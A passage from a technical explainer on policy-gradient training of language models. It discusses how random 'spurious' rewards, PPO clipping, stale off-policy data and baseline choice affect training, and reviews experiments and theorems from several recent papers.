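This holds even for stale data or inexact ratios, for which the mean weighted score E[h] is not zero. PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses, is an exception because the sign of A determines which scores it drops. The argument applies only if the program uses each response in a single gradient step. By a second step, the first has already moved the policy in a direction that depends on that response's reward, so the ratio and the advantage are correlated.

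Rescaling the gradient afterwards does not easily give the expected update a direction either. If rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely, swapping them reverses the sign of every advantage, so each unclipped gradient is as likely as its opposite. Limiting the gradient's length scales both by the same factor, so they still cancel on average.

Even when the expected update is zero, random rewards still move the policy, which can end a single run far from where it started. Distinguishing a systematic effect from this random movement takes several runs.

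### The *Spurious Rewards* experiments

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained language models on mathematics problems with random rewards and several other faulty reward signals. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics. They used GRPO without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, and trained on DeepScaleR, a collection of competition problems. Each batch contained 64 problems with 16 responses per problem. Each gradient step used 128 of these responses, so there were eight steps per batch, and clipping can affect all but the first.

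The model initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows its gains after 300 training steps.

| Reward signal | Which responses receive a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | those that match the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | those that match a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
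| Random | each response with probability 0.5 | 21.4 |
| Format | those with anything in the box meant for the final answer | 13.8 |

Only the random reward is equivalent to a baseline. The other rewards depend on the response, so they can change the expected gradient without breaking any condition. For example, Shao and colleagues suggest that an incorrect label may be close to the true answer and so reward reasoning that is mostly sound.

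They also varied the probability of a random reward. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.001, the model eventually gained 15 to 20 points, as it did with 0.5, though at different speeds. With probability 0 it did not change, since all advantages were zero. The gain at 0.001 is surprising because a group of 16 responses then contains a rewarded one only 1.6% of the time, so on average about one problem in a batch of 64 produced any gradient. With plain gradient steps, clipping requires at least two such problems in a batch, one to move the policy and another to be clipped in a later step, and only about a quarter of batches would have contained two. An optimizer with momentum keeps moving the policy between them, but clipping still had few samples to act on.

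The gains did not carry over to most other models. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more, including two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models and several from the Llama 3 and OLMo2 families. Both general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly improved with all the non-random signals, including incorrect labels. The Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random, incorrect and format rewards. Smaller models were less likely to benefit from random rewards, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math began to benefit only after about 100 steps.

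To explain the difference between models, Shao and colleagues looked at how each one reasoned. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9% of the responses with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of response had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, roughly half of the observed gain.

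Shao and colleagues found support for the connection by making the untrained model begin every response with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, which raised its accuracy by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points and that of Llama3.2-3B-Instruct by 28.6. When they withheld the reward from any response that contained Python, format rewards stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but incorrect labels helped as much as before on MATH-500, so code cannot be the only habit that training reinforced. They mention less repetition as another candidate.

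### How clipping can favour common answers

Random rewards contain no information about Python or anything else, so Shao and colleagues looked for a source of direction in the algorithm. Their derivation follows from the table of kept and dropped samples. Within the clip range, PPO keeps positive and negative advantages alike, and these cancel on average. Below the range it keeps only the positive ones, which push the probability back up. Above the range it keeps only the negative ones, which push it back down. Let μ be the average advantage when negative advantages count as zero. For random rewards the expected gradient is then

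μ · (E[∇ρ, counting only ρ < 1 − ε] − E[∇ρ, counting only ρ > 1 + ε])

Language-model training clips the ratio for each token separately. With random rewards, the expected gradient is zero while all ratios are inside the clipping range. When ratios move outside it, the expected gradient points back towards the policy that generated the batch.

This alone does not explain a lasting change, because the next batch comes from a new policy, and the pull is then towards that policy. Shao and colleagues hypothesize that an asymmetry also contributes, because the clipping range is proportional to a token's old probability. For a token with an old probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. For a token with an old probability of 0.02, it is 0.024. Rare tokens therefore reach the limit after small absolute gains, while common tokens can keep rising.

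The two-answer policy shows how this produces a drift. Suppose one answer has probability 0.8, every advantage is 1 or −1 at random, and the first step on a batch raises or lowers the policy's parameter θ by 0.25 with equal probability.

After a step down, the common answer's probability is 0.757. The rare answer's probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.243, a ratio of 1.22, so PPO drops the rare answer's positive advantages and keeps its negative ones. The expected gradient of the second step is then 0.092 towards the common answer. After a step up, the rare answer's probability is 0.163, a ratio of 0.815, which is still inside the clipping range, so the expected gradient is zero. The average over both cases is 0.046 towards the common answer.

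A reward of 1 for the common answer and 0 for the other would produce a gradient of 0.16 at a probability of 0.8. Random rewards produce a smaller drift, but they do so without any information about the answers. The drift makes the policy better if the common answer is right and worse if it is wrong. Shao and colleagues explain the failures on other models in the same way. OLMo2-7B-SFT, for example, wrote code in 98% of its responses but was right in only 21% of those, compared with 40% of the rest.

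### Training with clipping removed

If clipping causes the gains, they should disappear without it. Shao and colleagues tested this by deleting clipping from the objective, enlarging the minibatch to the size of the whole batch, or shrinking the batch to the size of one minibatch. The last two changes leave one gradient step per batch, so every ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped.

With clipping, random rewards raised accuracy by about 21 points and made the model write code more often. None of the three variants without clipping reproduced this over about 650 steps. The average probability of the tokens the model generated rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, as the asymmetry hypothesis predicts. But repeated runs without clipping varied widely, and some improved substantially by chance. In the first version of the work, from June 2025, Shao and colleagues therefore called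 clipping a conjectured cause and left the exact mechanism to future research. In the revised abstract of February 2026, they present clipping bias as the explanation.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this explanation with several runs in each condition. They copied the main settings, including the model, training problems, learning rate and group size, but used a different prompt. Their results were nearly the opposite. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%.

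These runs are good evidence against the claim that random rewards help only because of clipping. Chen and colleagues' supporting calculation is less convincing. They show that, with the settings of their experiment, the average absolute size of the unclipped training signal from a response is at least 17 times that of the correction made by upper clipping. But a small correction can still produce a systematic drift. Under random rewards, the unclipped signal is positive as often as negative, so it cancels over many responses, while a correction with a consistent direction accumulates. If the correction always pointed the same way, at a ratio of 17 it would match the noise in the unclipped signal after about 300 responses, and a batch contained 1,024.

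The gains without clipping also need an explanation, since the expected gradient is then zero. They may come from random movement of the parameters. Even if the parameters don't move on average, average accuracy can change because accuracy is not a linear function of them. In the two-answer example, equally likely steps up and down in θ raise the average success rate when it is below one half and lower it when it is above. For a language model, it is unknown whether this effect raises or lowers accuracy.

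Chen and colleagues offer a different account, which they call reward misalignment. In a group of G responses of which n are right, true rewards give the right responses a total advantage of n(G − n)/G before any division by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues calculate that random rewards remove, on average, all of this total. This helps explain why accuracy fluctuates less when a model gets most problems right, because the amount removed then varies less from group to group, but it does not explain why accuracy rises. The amount removed is also just as small for a model that gets nearly every problem wrong as for one that gets nearly every problem right.

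Their observation that stronger models benefit more does not depend on this theory. A version of Llama 8B trained on outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved with random rewards, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. On a harder set of training problems from past AIME competitions, the same Llama model and the 32-billion-parameter QwQ improved early in training, while the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fluctuated with little improvement.

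According to Chen and colleagues, a third group, Oertell and others, saw no consistent improvement from random rewards and sometimes a decline. Oertell and others used a learning rate one fifth as large, smaller batches, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, so their result does not directly contradict the earlier ones.

### What clipping does to entropy

The experiments agree better on how clipping affects the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over different responses. In Chen and colleagues' runs with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. We would expect this fall if clipping favours common tokens, and it is consistent with the rising token probabilities that Shao and colleagues measured.

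Entropy rises without clipping even though the expected gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues show that random steps still change the average entropy, by an amount proportional to the square of the step size. With two possible answers and natural policy gradient, entropy falls on average if the more common answer has a probability below about 0.82 and rises if the probability is above that. A policy that already strongly favors one answer can lose little entropy by moving further toward it, but can gain more by moving away. They estimated the corresponding quantity for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training problems, with 64 responses to each, and found that entropy should rise on 358 of them.

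Lower entropy did not reliably mean higher accuracy. In some unclipped runs, accuracy and entropy rose together. On the AIME training problems, clipping reduced entropy without improving accuracy. Making a policy more certain helps when its most common answers tend to be right, which is often not the case on hard problems.

Clipping also kept training stable. Without it, the distilled Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients became extremely large and its accuracy collapsed. Removing clipping to avoid its bias can therefore harm training more than the bias does.

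The derivation of a nonzero expected gradient under clipping holds, and two groups have observed the shift towards more probable tokens that this gradient would produce. The evidence that the shift caused the 21.4-point gain is much weaker, because similar gains occur without clipping.

### Leaked test problems and low starting scores

Neither clipping nor random drift explains why a change unrelated to the rewards would improve a mathematics score. One proposed explanation is that the model saw the test problems during its original training (contamination), and random rewards make it more likely to recall the solutions it memorized. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) makes this case for Qwen's mathematics models and MATH-500.

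Contamination and clipping bias are compatible explanations. Clipping could push the model towards its most probable responses, which could be correct because of contamination. Contamination could also explain gains in unclipped runs, if random drift is enough to make the model produce a memorized answer.

Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems are consistent with this. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards and incorrect labels each raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true rewards. On the 2025 AIME, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, true rewards had a clear advantage, and the other signals changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Scores on this competition are noisy, so the contrast is only suggestive. The model also often solved familiar problems after the researchers changed the numbers, which is evidence against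 simple memorization of answers. However, when they retold the problems with a different story, the model stopped writing code.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the model and identifies layers that appear to switch it from reasoning to recall. For these tests, it counts a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This assumes part of the conclusion, because a model can also start solving a problem for other reasons, such as writing code more often.

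Chen and colleagues reject contamination as a full explanation because the distilled Llama model also improved. But they describe that model as uncontaminated in one place and say in another that both its base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. They also note that the DeepScaleR problems do not come from the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math's training data. This makes it less likely that the training problems leaked, but the objection concerns leaked test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's failure to improve is better evidence. That model may also be contaminated, and if it is, contamination alone is not enough to produce a gain, though it could still contribute to one.

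A separate objection is that the starting score of 49.4% understates what the model could already do. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same group, reports that an irrelevant prompt of typesetting filler raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. This is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains presented as improved reasoning should at least exceed what better prompting achieves without training. If changing the prompt can recover most of the gain from random rewards, much of that gain probably reflects how the model presents or approaches its answers rather than new mathematical ability.

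The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including spurious rewards as a control. This advice is sound whatever the mechanism, because random rewards can also improve Qwen2.5-Math. An improvement on that model alone is therefore poor evidence that a new reward works.

### Changing the clip range

A narrower clip range makes PPO drop more samples. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards at ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.1, with six runs of each. At both settings, some runs failed to improve, and the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500, as successful runs did at ε = 0.2. A narrower range tended to make the successful runs more alike. If clipping bias drove the gains, one would expect them to depend more on ε.

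DAPO raises the upper limit and keeps the lower one, so that rare tokens with positive advantages can gain more probability before PPO's rule drops them from the update. This is meant to preserve exploration, which the symmetric range can reduce even with true rewards. The effect of the higher limit on the bias depends on how far the policy has moved. The table continues the earlier example, in which the common answer has probability 0.8 and advantages are 1 or −1 at random. Positive values in the table favour the common answer.

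| First step in θ, up or down | Average gradient of the second step, range 0.8 to 1.2 | Average gradient of the second step, range 0.8 to 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.046 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.014 | −0.033 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

For a first step of 0.25, the higher limit removes the bias. For 0.3, it reverses the bias, because the rare answer's ratio now leaves the range only when its probability falls, and PPO then pushes that probability back up. For 0.5, the ratio leaves the range with either limit, whether the probability rises or falls, so raising the limit has no effect. Raising the upper limit works against the drift towards common answers, but it does not make the expected gradient zero in general.

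Another option is to apply the same rule to positive and negative advantages, for example by dropping every sample whose ratio leaves the range. With random rewards and mean-centred advantages, the bias then disappears because positive and negative samples are dropped at the same ratios. A fixed baseline can still change the update, because the mean weighted score of the remaining samples need not be zero.

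Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which avoids both problems. Their objective leaves the ratio unclipped and subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the old and new policies. This objective is linear in the advantage, so a fixed baseline cancels from the expected gradient when the ratios are exact and the multiple is fixed. On the seven robot tasks, the best fixed multiple scored 0.72 and the best automatically adjusted one scored 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping.

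Taking a single gradient step per batch also removes the bias, since all ratios are then 1. But each step needs fresh responses, and PPO's objective was introduced to reuse data.

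## Stale data used without correction: Asymmetric REINFORCE

Some methods leave out PPO's importance ratio and apply the REINFORCE update to old samples as if the current policy had generated them. The mean weighted score is then generally not zero, so the baseline affects which policy training ends with as well as how noisy training is.

### Why training reuses old samples

Strictly on-policy training wastes time and data. Before each update, the current model has to generate a batch of responses and a checker has to score them. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues point out in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that scoring can take minutes or hours when a model writes code, acts on the web or waits for human feedback. The algorithm then has to discard the whole batch after one gradient step.

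Many training systems generate responses on one group of processors, train on another, and copy the new weights to the generators only occasionally. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies two settings that make data stale: the number of training steps between copies, and the delay between generating a batch and using it. The paper also mentions deliberate reuse, such as replaying past attempts or adding expert demonstrations.

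The standard correction, covered in the next section, weights each response by its importance ratio, which becomes very noisy for long responses. Leaving out the correction avoids this noise but changes the expected update.

### How the baseline enters the expected update

In the two-answer example, suppose the behaviour policy was right with probability 0.8, while the current policy is right with probability 0.5. This could happen if the data came from a stronger model. Right answers contribute 0.8 · (1 − b) · 0.5 to the expected update, and wrong answers contribute 0.2 · (−b) · (−0.5). The total is

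0.4 − 0.3b

This is 0.4 for b = 0, 0.16 for b = 0.8 and −0.2 for b = 2, while the true gradient is 0.25. At b = 2, right answers have an advantage of −1 and wrong answers −2. With fresh data, the larger penalty for wrong answers would move the policy towards the right answer. But in the old data, right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, so their total penalty is larger and the policy moves towards the wrong answer.

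For a current success rate of p, the identity from the introduction gives

expected update = 0.16 + (0.8 − b)(0.8 − p)

The first term is the covariance between reward and score, which always pushes the policy towards the right answer. The second contains the mean weighted score, 0.8 − p. If b is below 0.8, the second term pulls the policy's success rate towards 0.8, the proportion of right answers in the data. If b is above 0.8, it pushes the success rate away from 0.8. With stale data the pull can be useful, because it keeps the policy close to the data.

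This restraint matters because the first term does not shrink as the policy improves. At p = 0.99, fresh data contain almost no wrong answers, and the true gradient is 0.0099. But 20% of the answers in the old data are wrong, so with b = 0.8 the expected update remains 0.16, about sixteen times the true gradient.

| Baseline b | Expected update at p = 0.5 | Expected update at p = 0.99 | Success rate after long training on the same data |
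|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.18 | 0.889 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.008 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.8 (the data's mean reward) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 1 from a start above 0.267, 0 from below |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.39 | 1 from a start above 0.667, 0 from below |

With b = −1, the pull towards the data balances the reward term at 0.889, so the policy becomes better than the data but not optimal. With b = 0.5, the pull is too weak to keep the policy from reaching 1. With b = 1.1, a policy that starts below 0.267 moves away from the data in the wrong direction and ends at 0.

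### Where training on fixed data ends

Arnal and colleagues call this uncorrected update Asymmetric REINFORCE, or AsymRE, because the baseline sets the balance between learning from successes and learning from failures. With rewards of 0 and 1, a baseline of 0 amounts to supervised learning on the right answers, and a baseline of 1 only penalizes wrong ones. They argue that a model has less to learn from another model's failures than from its own, since it might never have made the same mistakes. On stale data it should therefore use a lower baseline, to put more weight on successes.

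Their main theorem describes where training ends for a tabular softmax policy. Such a policy has a separate parameter, called a logit, for each action, and an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. The theorem concerns the expected update, so it ignores sampling noise, and it assumes that the behaviour policy gives every action a positive probability. Let μ(a) be that probability, m the behaviour policy's mean reward, and

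c(a) = μ(a) · (r(a) − b)

The expected update to the logit of action a is then

c(a) − (m − b) · π(a)

While the data stay the same, c(a) is constant. When b is below m, the second term slows an action's growth, and this effect gets stronger as the action's current probability rises. The term is zero when b = m. When b is above m, it speeds the growth of whichever action is already likely. The theorem treats these three cases separately.

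When b is below m, training always ends at the same policy, wherever it starts:

π(a) = max(c(a) − τ, 0) / (m − b)

The number τ is the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. Actions with c(a) below τ get probability zero. If b is below every reward, τ is zero and every action keeps some probability, equal to its old probability multiplied by (r(a) − b)/(m − b). For b = −1 in the two-answer example, this gives a new probability of 0.8 · 2/1.8 = 0.889.

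When b equals m, each logit grows at a constant rate c(a), and the action with the largest c(a) eventually takes all the probability. If several actions tie for the largest, they share the probability in their initial proportions. When b is above m, the starting policy affects which action ends up with all the probability. An action can do so only if its c(a) is less than b − m below the largest.

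Arnal and colleagues describe the loss of actions at b = m as an abrupt phase transition. Under their formula, actions can also be lost earlier, because when b is below m, an action survives only if its c(a) is within m − b of the largest c(a). This margin shrinks to zero as b approaches m, so usually only one action remains before b reaches m.

### Losing the best action

The surviving action may not be the best, because c(a) depends on both the action's reward and how often it appears in the data. Yao and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, which the behaviour policy chose with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With the mean reward of 0.58 as the baseline, c(a) is 0.132 for the second action and 0.042 for the third, so training converges to the second-best action.

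A second theorem by Arnal and colleagues covers repeated training, where the final policy of each round generates the data for the next. As long as b is below the first behaviour policy's mean reward, no round lowers the mean reward. The policy's probability concentrates exponentially fast on actions that share a single reward value, which is the best available only if b is below a second threshold. The following figures apply the paper's formulas to the three-action example, where the second threshold is 0.4.

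| Baseline b | Shares of the actions worth 0, 0.8 and 1 after one round | Mean reward after one round | Rounds until the best action is the most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 19%, 68%, 13% | 0.67 | 18 |
| 0 | 0%, 83%, 17% | 0.83 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 0%, 91%, 9% | 0.82 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.80 | never |
| 0.58 (the mean reward) | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.80 | never |

After one round, a baseline of 0.5 does almost as well as a baseline of 0, but it removes the best action from the policy, so that action will not appear in later data either. A very low baseline keeps the action but slows progress. When b is below every reward, one round raises the mean reward by exactly the variance of the rewards divided by m − b, so the gain shrinks as b falls.

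In practice a round has a limited number of steps, so the policy moves only part of the way to its limit. Arnal and colleagues conclude that the longer the policy trains between data refreshes, the lower the baseline needs to be. This advice may not apply to online training, for which the next section describes an opposite finding.

### A hundred-armed bandit

Arnal and colleagues first tested the theory on a bandit problem, in which the policy repeatedly chooses among fixed options, or arms. There were 100 arms, with expected rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The behaviour policy chose some arms far more often than others, regardless of their reward. It chose the most likely arm about 9.5% of the time and the least likely about 0.0005%. Its mean reward was about 0.54, compared with 0.999 for the best arm.

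The policy trained on this fixed data reached a mean reward of at most about 0.89, whatever the baseline. Moving the baseline closer to 0.54 improved results up to a point. Many arms kept some probability while the baseline was below 0.54, but only one did once the baseline crossed that value.

They then ran 40 rounds of 500 steps, using the latest policy to generate the data for each new round. Every round improved the policy when the baseline was below 0.54, but at or above 0.54 the policy settled on an inferior arm in the first round and never recovered. Baselines of 0.525 and 0.54, just below the critical value, ended at a worse policy than baselines of 0.5 or less. The baseline that looks best after one round can therefore be a poor choice for a longer run, as in the three-action example.

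### Llama and Qwen with data up to 250 steps old

For language models, Arnal and colleagues used a group-mean baseline over eight responses per prompt and added a constant, δV. The critical value for each prompt is the behaviour policy's mean reward on that prompt, which differs between easy and hard prompts, so a single fixed baseline would not work well. The group mean follows these differences. With δV = 0, every prompt is at its critical value, and the expected update on stale data is the covariance term alone, apart from the usual factor of 7/8. A negative δV restores the pull toward the behaviour policy.

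The experiments trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition-style problems. Right answers earned 1 and wrong answers −1. The model that generated the responses received new weights only every 250 gradient steps. Each step used 128 responses, so training used 32,000 responses between refreshes.

As δV rose towards zero from below, training accuracy tended to increase, and test accuracy also increased, but less. At zero and above, both collapsed, sooner for larger values and only at the very end of the run for δV = 0. Each result is an average over three runs. To check that the collapse was not due to chance, Arnal and colleagues trained the Llama model seven more times with δV = 0 and seven times with δV = −0.1. All seven runs at zero collapsed, while those at −0.1 were more stable. The rewards in this study are two points apart,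 so a shift of 0.1 is equivalent to 0.05 on the usual scale of 0 to 1.

Only the baseline differed between the two sets of runs, so this comparison is good evidence that a small change in the baseline can prevent a failure. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and with 142,000 problems from another dataset, NuminaMath, supported this conclusion.

The theorem explains where training fails better than it explains how. Applied to each prompt separately, it predicts that at δV = 0 the model would concentrate on its most common right response, losing variety but gaining training accuracy. Instead, accuracy fell. Arnal and colleagues attribute this to the loss of variety, which is harmless when a model has only one problem to solve but damaging when it has thousands. The entropy of the models' responses did fall faster with higher baselines. The theorem assumes a tabular policy, which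 has separate parameters for every prompt, so it cannot describe how concentrating on one response to a prompt damages the responses to other prompts.

With the same delay of 250 steps, AsymRE with δV = −0.1 learned faster than GRPO and reached a higher test accuracy. Arnal and colleagues say that a definite conclusion needs further tests. The two algorithms also differ in more than the baseline, since GRPO uses importance ratios, clipping and division by the standard deviation.

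### Lowering the baseline as imitation

Yao and colleagues interpret the lowered baseline differently. If the baseline is s below the group mean, each response's advantage is its usual group-mean advantage plus s. The update is the group-mean update plus s times the average score of the responses in the data. The added term makes all of these responses more probable, as supervised training on them would. With many samples, it also reduces the KL divergence from the old policy to the current one.

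In the two-answer example, this imitation term is (0.8 − b)(0.8 − p). The first factor, the distance between the mean reward and the baseline, sets its strength. The second factor makes the term zero when the policy reproduces the proportions in the data, at p = 0.8. On this view, AsymRE works because it regularizes the policy towards older responses, and the focus on successes is a side effect.

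The imitation does not distinguish between good and bad responses. If all eight responses to a prompt are wrong, subtracting the group mean gives each an advantage of zero. With δV = −0.1, each instead gets an advantage of +0.1, and training makes all eight more probable. This extra push would average out to zero with fresh data, but with stale data it holds the policy near the old one, even where the old one always failed. Yao and colleagues discuss an alternative that gives high-reward responses more weight, which adds an imitation term that favours them. On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way earned higher rewards than one trained with GRPO, at a similar KL divergence from the initial model.

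Yao and colleagues also derive the group-mean update without assuming anything about where the responses came from. They start from an objective that rewards good responses and penalizes divergence from the current policy. At its optimum, the reward minus a multiple of the change in log-probability must be equal for any two responses to the same prompt. One gradient step to reduce the squared violations of this condition produces exactly the group-mean update. They stress that this derivation does not guarantee convergence to the best policy on arbitrary data, and their three-action example shows how convergence can fail.

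Methods other than imitation can also limit how far the policy moves, and with such a limit, uncorrected stale data can work with an ordinary group-mean baseline. Yao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using data of varying staleness. Plain REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline collapsed. When they added PPO's rule for dropping samples but still did not multiply the scores by importance ratios, the model performed almost the same as with GRPO. Widening the range of allowed ratios from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3 made training faster without destabilizing it, except when all the data came from the initial model.

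### Which updates leave the best policy alone

A minimal requirement for a training method is that it should not move a policy that is already optimal. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, determine which uncorrected and corrected updates meet this requirement. They consider every update of the form

average over the data of: w(y) · (R(y) − b) · score of y

Here y is a whole response, w(y) is any weight, and b may depend on the prompt and the policy but not on the response. R(y) is either the plain reward or the reward minus a KL penalty, β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π_ref is a fixed reference policy and β sets the penalty's strength. An update is called consistent if it is exactly zero at the optimal policy for every next token.

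Their result assumes that the chosen tokens fully determine what comes next, as in plain text generation, and that the reference policy could have produced every response in the data. Under these assumptions, there are only two ways for an update to be consistent:

- The weight w(y) is proportional, at the optimal policy, to the exact importance ratio of the whole response. Without a KL penalty this is the only way, although the condition does not apply to responses whose reward happens to equal the baseline.
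- With a KL penalty, the weight can be arbitrary if the baseline at the optimal policy equals the highest achievable value of the penalized objective for that prompt. The mean of R(y) over the data has this value at the optimum, so a group mean of the penalized rewards estimates the right baseline.

The two-answer example shows the difference between consistency and convergence. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always answers correctly, and the expected update at that policy is 0.2b. This is zero only when b = 0, because wrong answers then have zero advantage. With b = 0.5, training does approach a success rate of 1, but the update never falls below 0.1 and keeps increasing the parameter θ indefinitely. This is harmless for a policy with one parameter, but a language model's responses share parameters, so the continuing update could keep changing other behaviour.

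To see how the KL penalty helps, suppose the reference policy chooses each answer half the time and β = 0.5. The optimal policy is then right with probability 0.881. At this policy, the penalized reward is 0.717 for both answers, because the KL term offsets the right answer's higher reward. A baseline of 0.717 therefore makes both advantages and the update zero, however often each answer appears in the data.

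If the environment responds randomly, as a search engine or another person might, penalized rewards are equal only on average, so the second route generally fails. Consistency is also weaker than unbiasedness because it concerns the update at only one policy. At other policies, a consistent update can point in a different direction from the true gradient.

### Lowering the baseline as pessimism

Cao and colleagues also study what a lowered baseline adds to the KL-penalized update. They write the shift as δ and subtract it from the group mean, so a δ of 0.1 is the same change as a δV of −0.1 in the notation of Arnal and colleagues.

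Without the shift, the update reduces the variance of the penalized rewards within each prompt's data. This variance is zero at the optimal policy, but can also be zero at many others. It is measured only on responses in the data, so a policy can give a large share of its probability to other responses without increasing it. The shift also trains the policy to imitate the data, which favours policies that stay close to the data.

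A standard remedy for this problem in reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset is pessimism, which means assuming that poorly covered actions are bad until there is evidence otherwise. Cao and colleagues show that the lowered baseline has this effect. Under certain conditions, minimizing the variance plus the imitation term gives the same policy as a game against an adversary. For each candidate policy, the adversary picks the least favourable reward function that still fits the data reasonably well. The game selects the policy that does best under the reward function picked against it.

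The shift also changes how much data coverage Cao and colleagues' guarantees require. With the shift, the data no longer have to cover the behaviour of every policy the model could learn, and the trained policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The guarantee with the shift requires the set of possible policies to be closed under a kind of averaging that multiplies powers of two policies' response probabilities and rescales the result. Cao and colleagues do not know how to remove this assumption, which may not hold for models that generate text token by token. Both guarantees, with and without the shift, also require the KL penalty, which Arnal and colleagues did not use in their experiments.

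Shifting the baseline moves the solution away from the true optimum and towards the data. In the KL example, with data that are right 80% of the time, lowering the baseline by 0.1 reduces the final success rate from 0.881 to about 0.871. The shift that Cao and colleagues recommend is proportional to one over the square root of the number of prompts, so this reduction disappears as the dataset grows.

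### Tests on a small decision tree

Cao and colleagues tested these predictions on a problem small enough to calculate exactly. The policy makes six left-or-right choices in a row. At each step, one option earns 1 and the other −1, and the reference policy picks either with equal probability. In the first test, the behaviour policy chose the better option 97% of the time, and the data consisted of 128 groups of eight attempts. The table gives medians over 50 datasets. The shortfall is the optimal policy's KL-penalized objective minus the trained policy's.

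| Amount by which the baseline is lowered | Shortfall | Expected number of choices per attempt that never occur in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 0.85 |
| 0.004 | 0.0027 | 0.003 |
| 0.039 (recommended) | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 0.31 | 0.0041 | 0.00003 |
| 3.9 | 0.043 | 0.000003 |
| Imitation only | 0.057 | 0 |

Even a tenth of the recommended shift reduced the shortfall by a factor of about 500. Shifts larger than recommended reduced performance somewhat, but in this test even pure imitation did far better than no shift. The shift was still needed with more data. When the behaviour policy took the worse option only once in a thousand choices, the unshifted method still had a shortfall of about 1.5 with a million groups, compared with 0.0002 for the shifted method.

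The shift helped less when the data were more varied. With a stronger KL penalty and a behaviour policy that took the worse option 30% of the time, the median shortfall was 0.012 without the shift and 0.005 with it. In some of these datasets, the unshifted method had almost no shortfall.

In one setting, with β = 1.6, the shift barely changed the shortfall, which was 0.78 without it and 0.77 with it. The shift keeps the policy close to the data, which helps only if the data resemble the policy one wants. Here the penalty is so strong that the optimal policy takes the worse option 22% of the time, but the behaviour policy took it only 1% of the time.

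## Truncated importance weights and mismatched training and inference engines

An algorithm can also correct for stale data by multiplying each score by its importance ratio. With exact ratios, the baseline again has no effect on the expected gradient. But exact ratios are very noisy for long responses, so most programs limit them, and the baseline then affects the expected gradient. This also matters for language-model training that is meant to be on-policy, because the program that generates the responses and the program that computes the gradients usually assign slightly different probabilities to the same text.

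### Full and limited weights

In the previous section's example, the behaviour policy was right with probability 0.8 and the current policy is right with probability 0.5. The importance ratio is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for a right answer and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a wrong one. With these weights, right answers contribute 0.8 · 0.625 · (1 − b) · 0.5 = 0.25(1 − b) to the expected update, and wrong answers contribute 0.2 · 2.5 · (−b) · (−0.5) = 0.25b. These sum to 0.25, the true gradient, for every baseline b.

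Now suppose the program truncates the ratios at 1, which means lowering any larger ratio to 1. The weight on right answers stays at 0.625, but the weight on wrong answers falls from 2.5 to 1, so they contribute only 0.1b. The expected update becomes

0.25 − 0.15b

The table compares this with other common rules. Masking sets the weight to zero when the ratio is outside a given range. Clipping moves a ratio outside the range to the nearest end. Here, unlike in PPO, it does so regardless of the sign of the advantage.

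| Rule | Weights for right and wrong answers | Expected update | At b = 0 | At b = 0.8 | At b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
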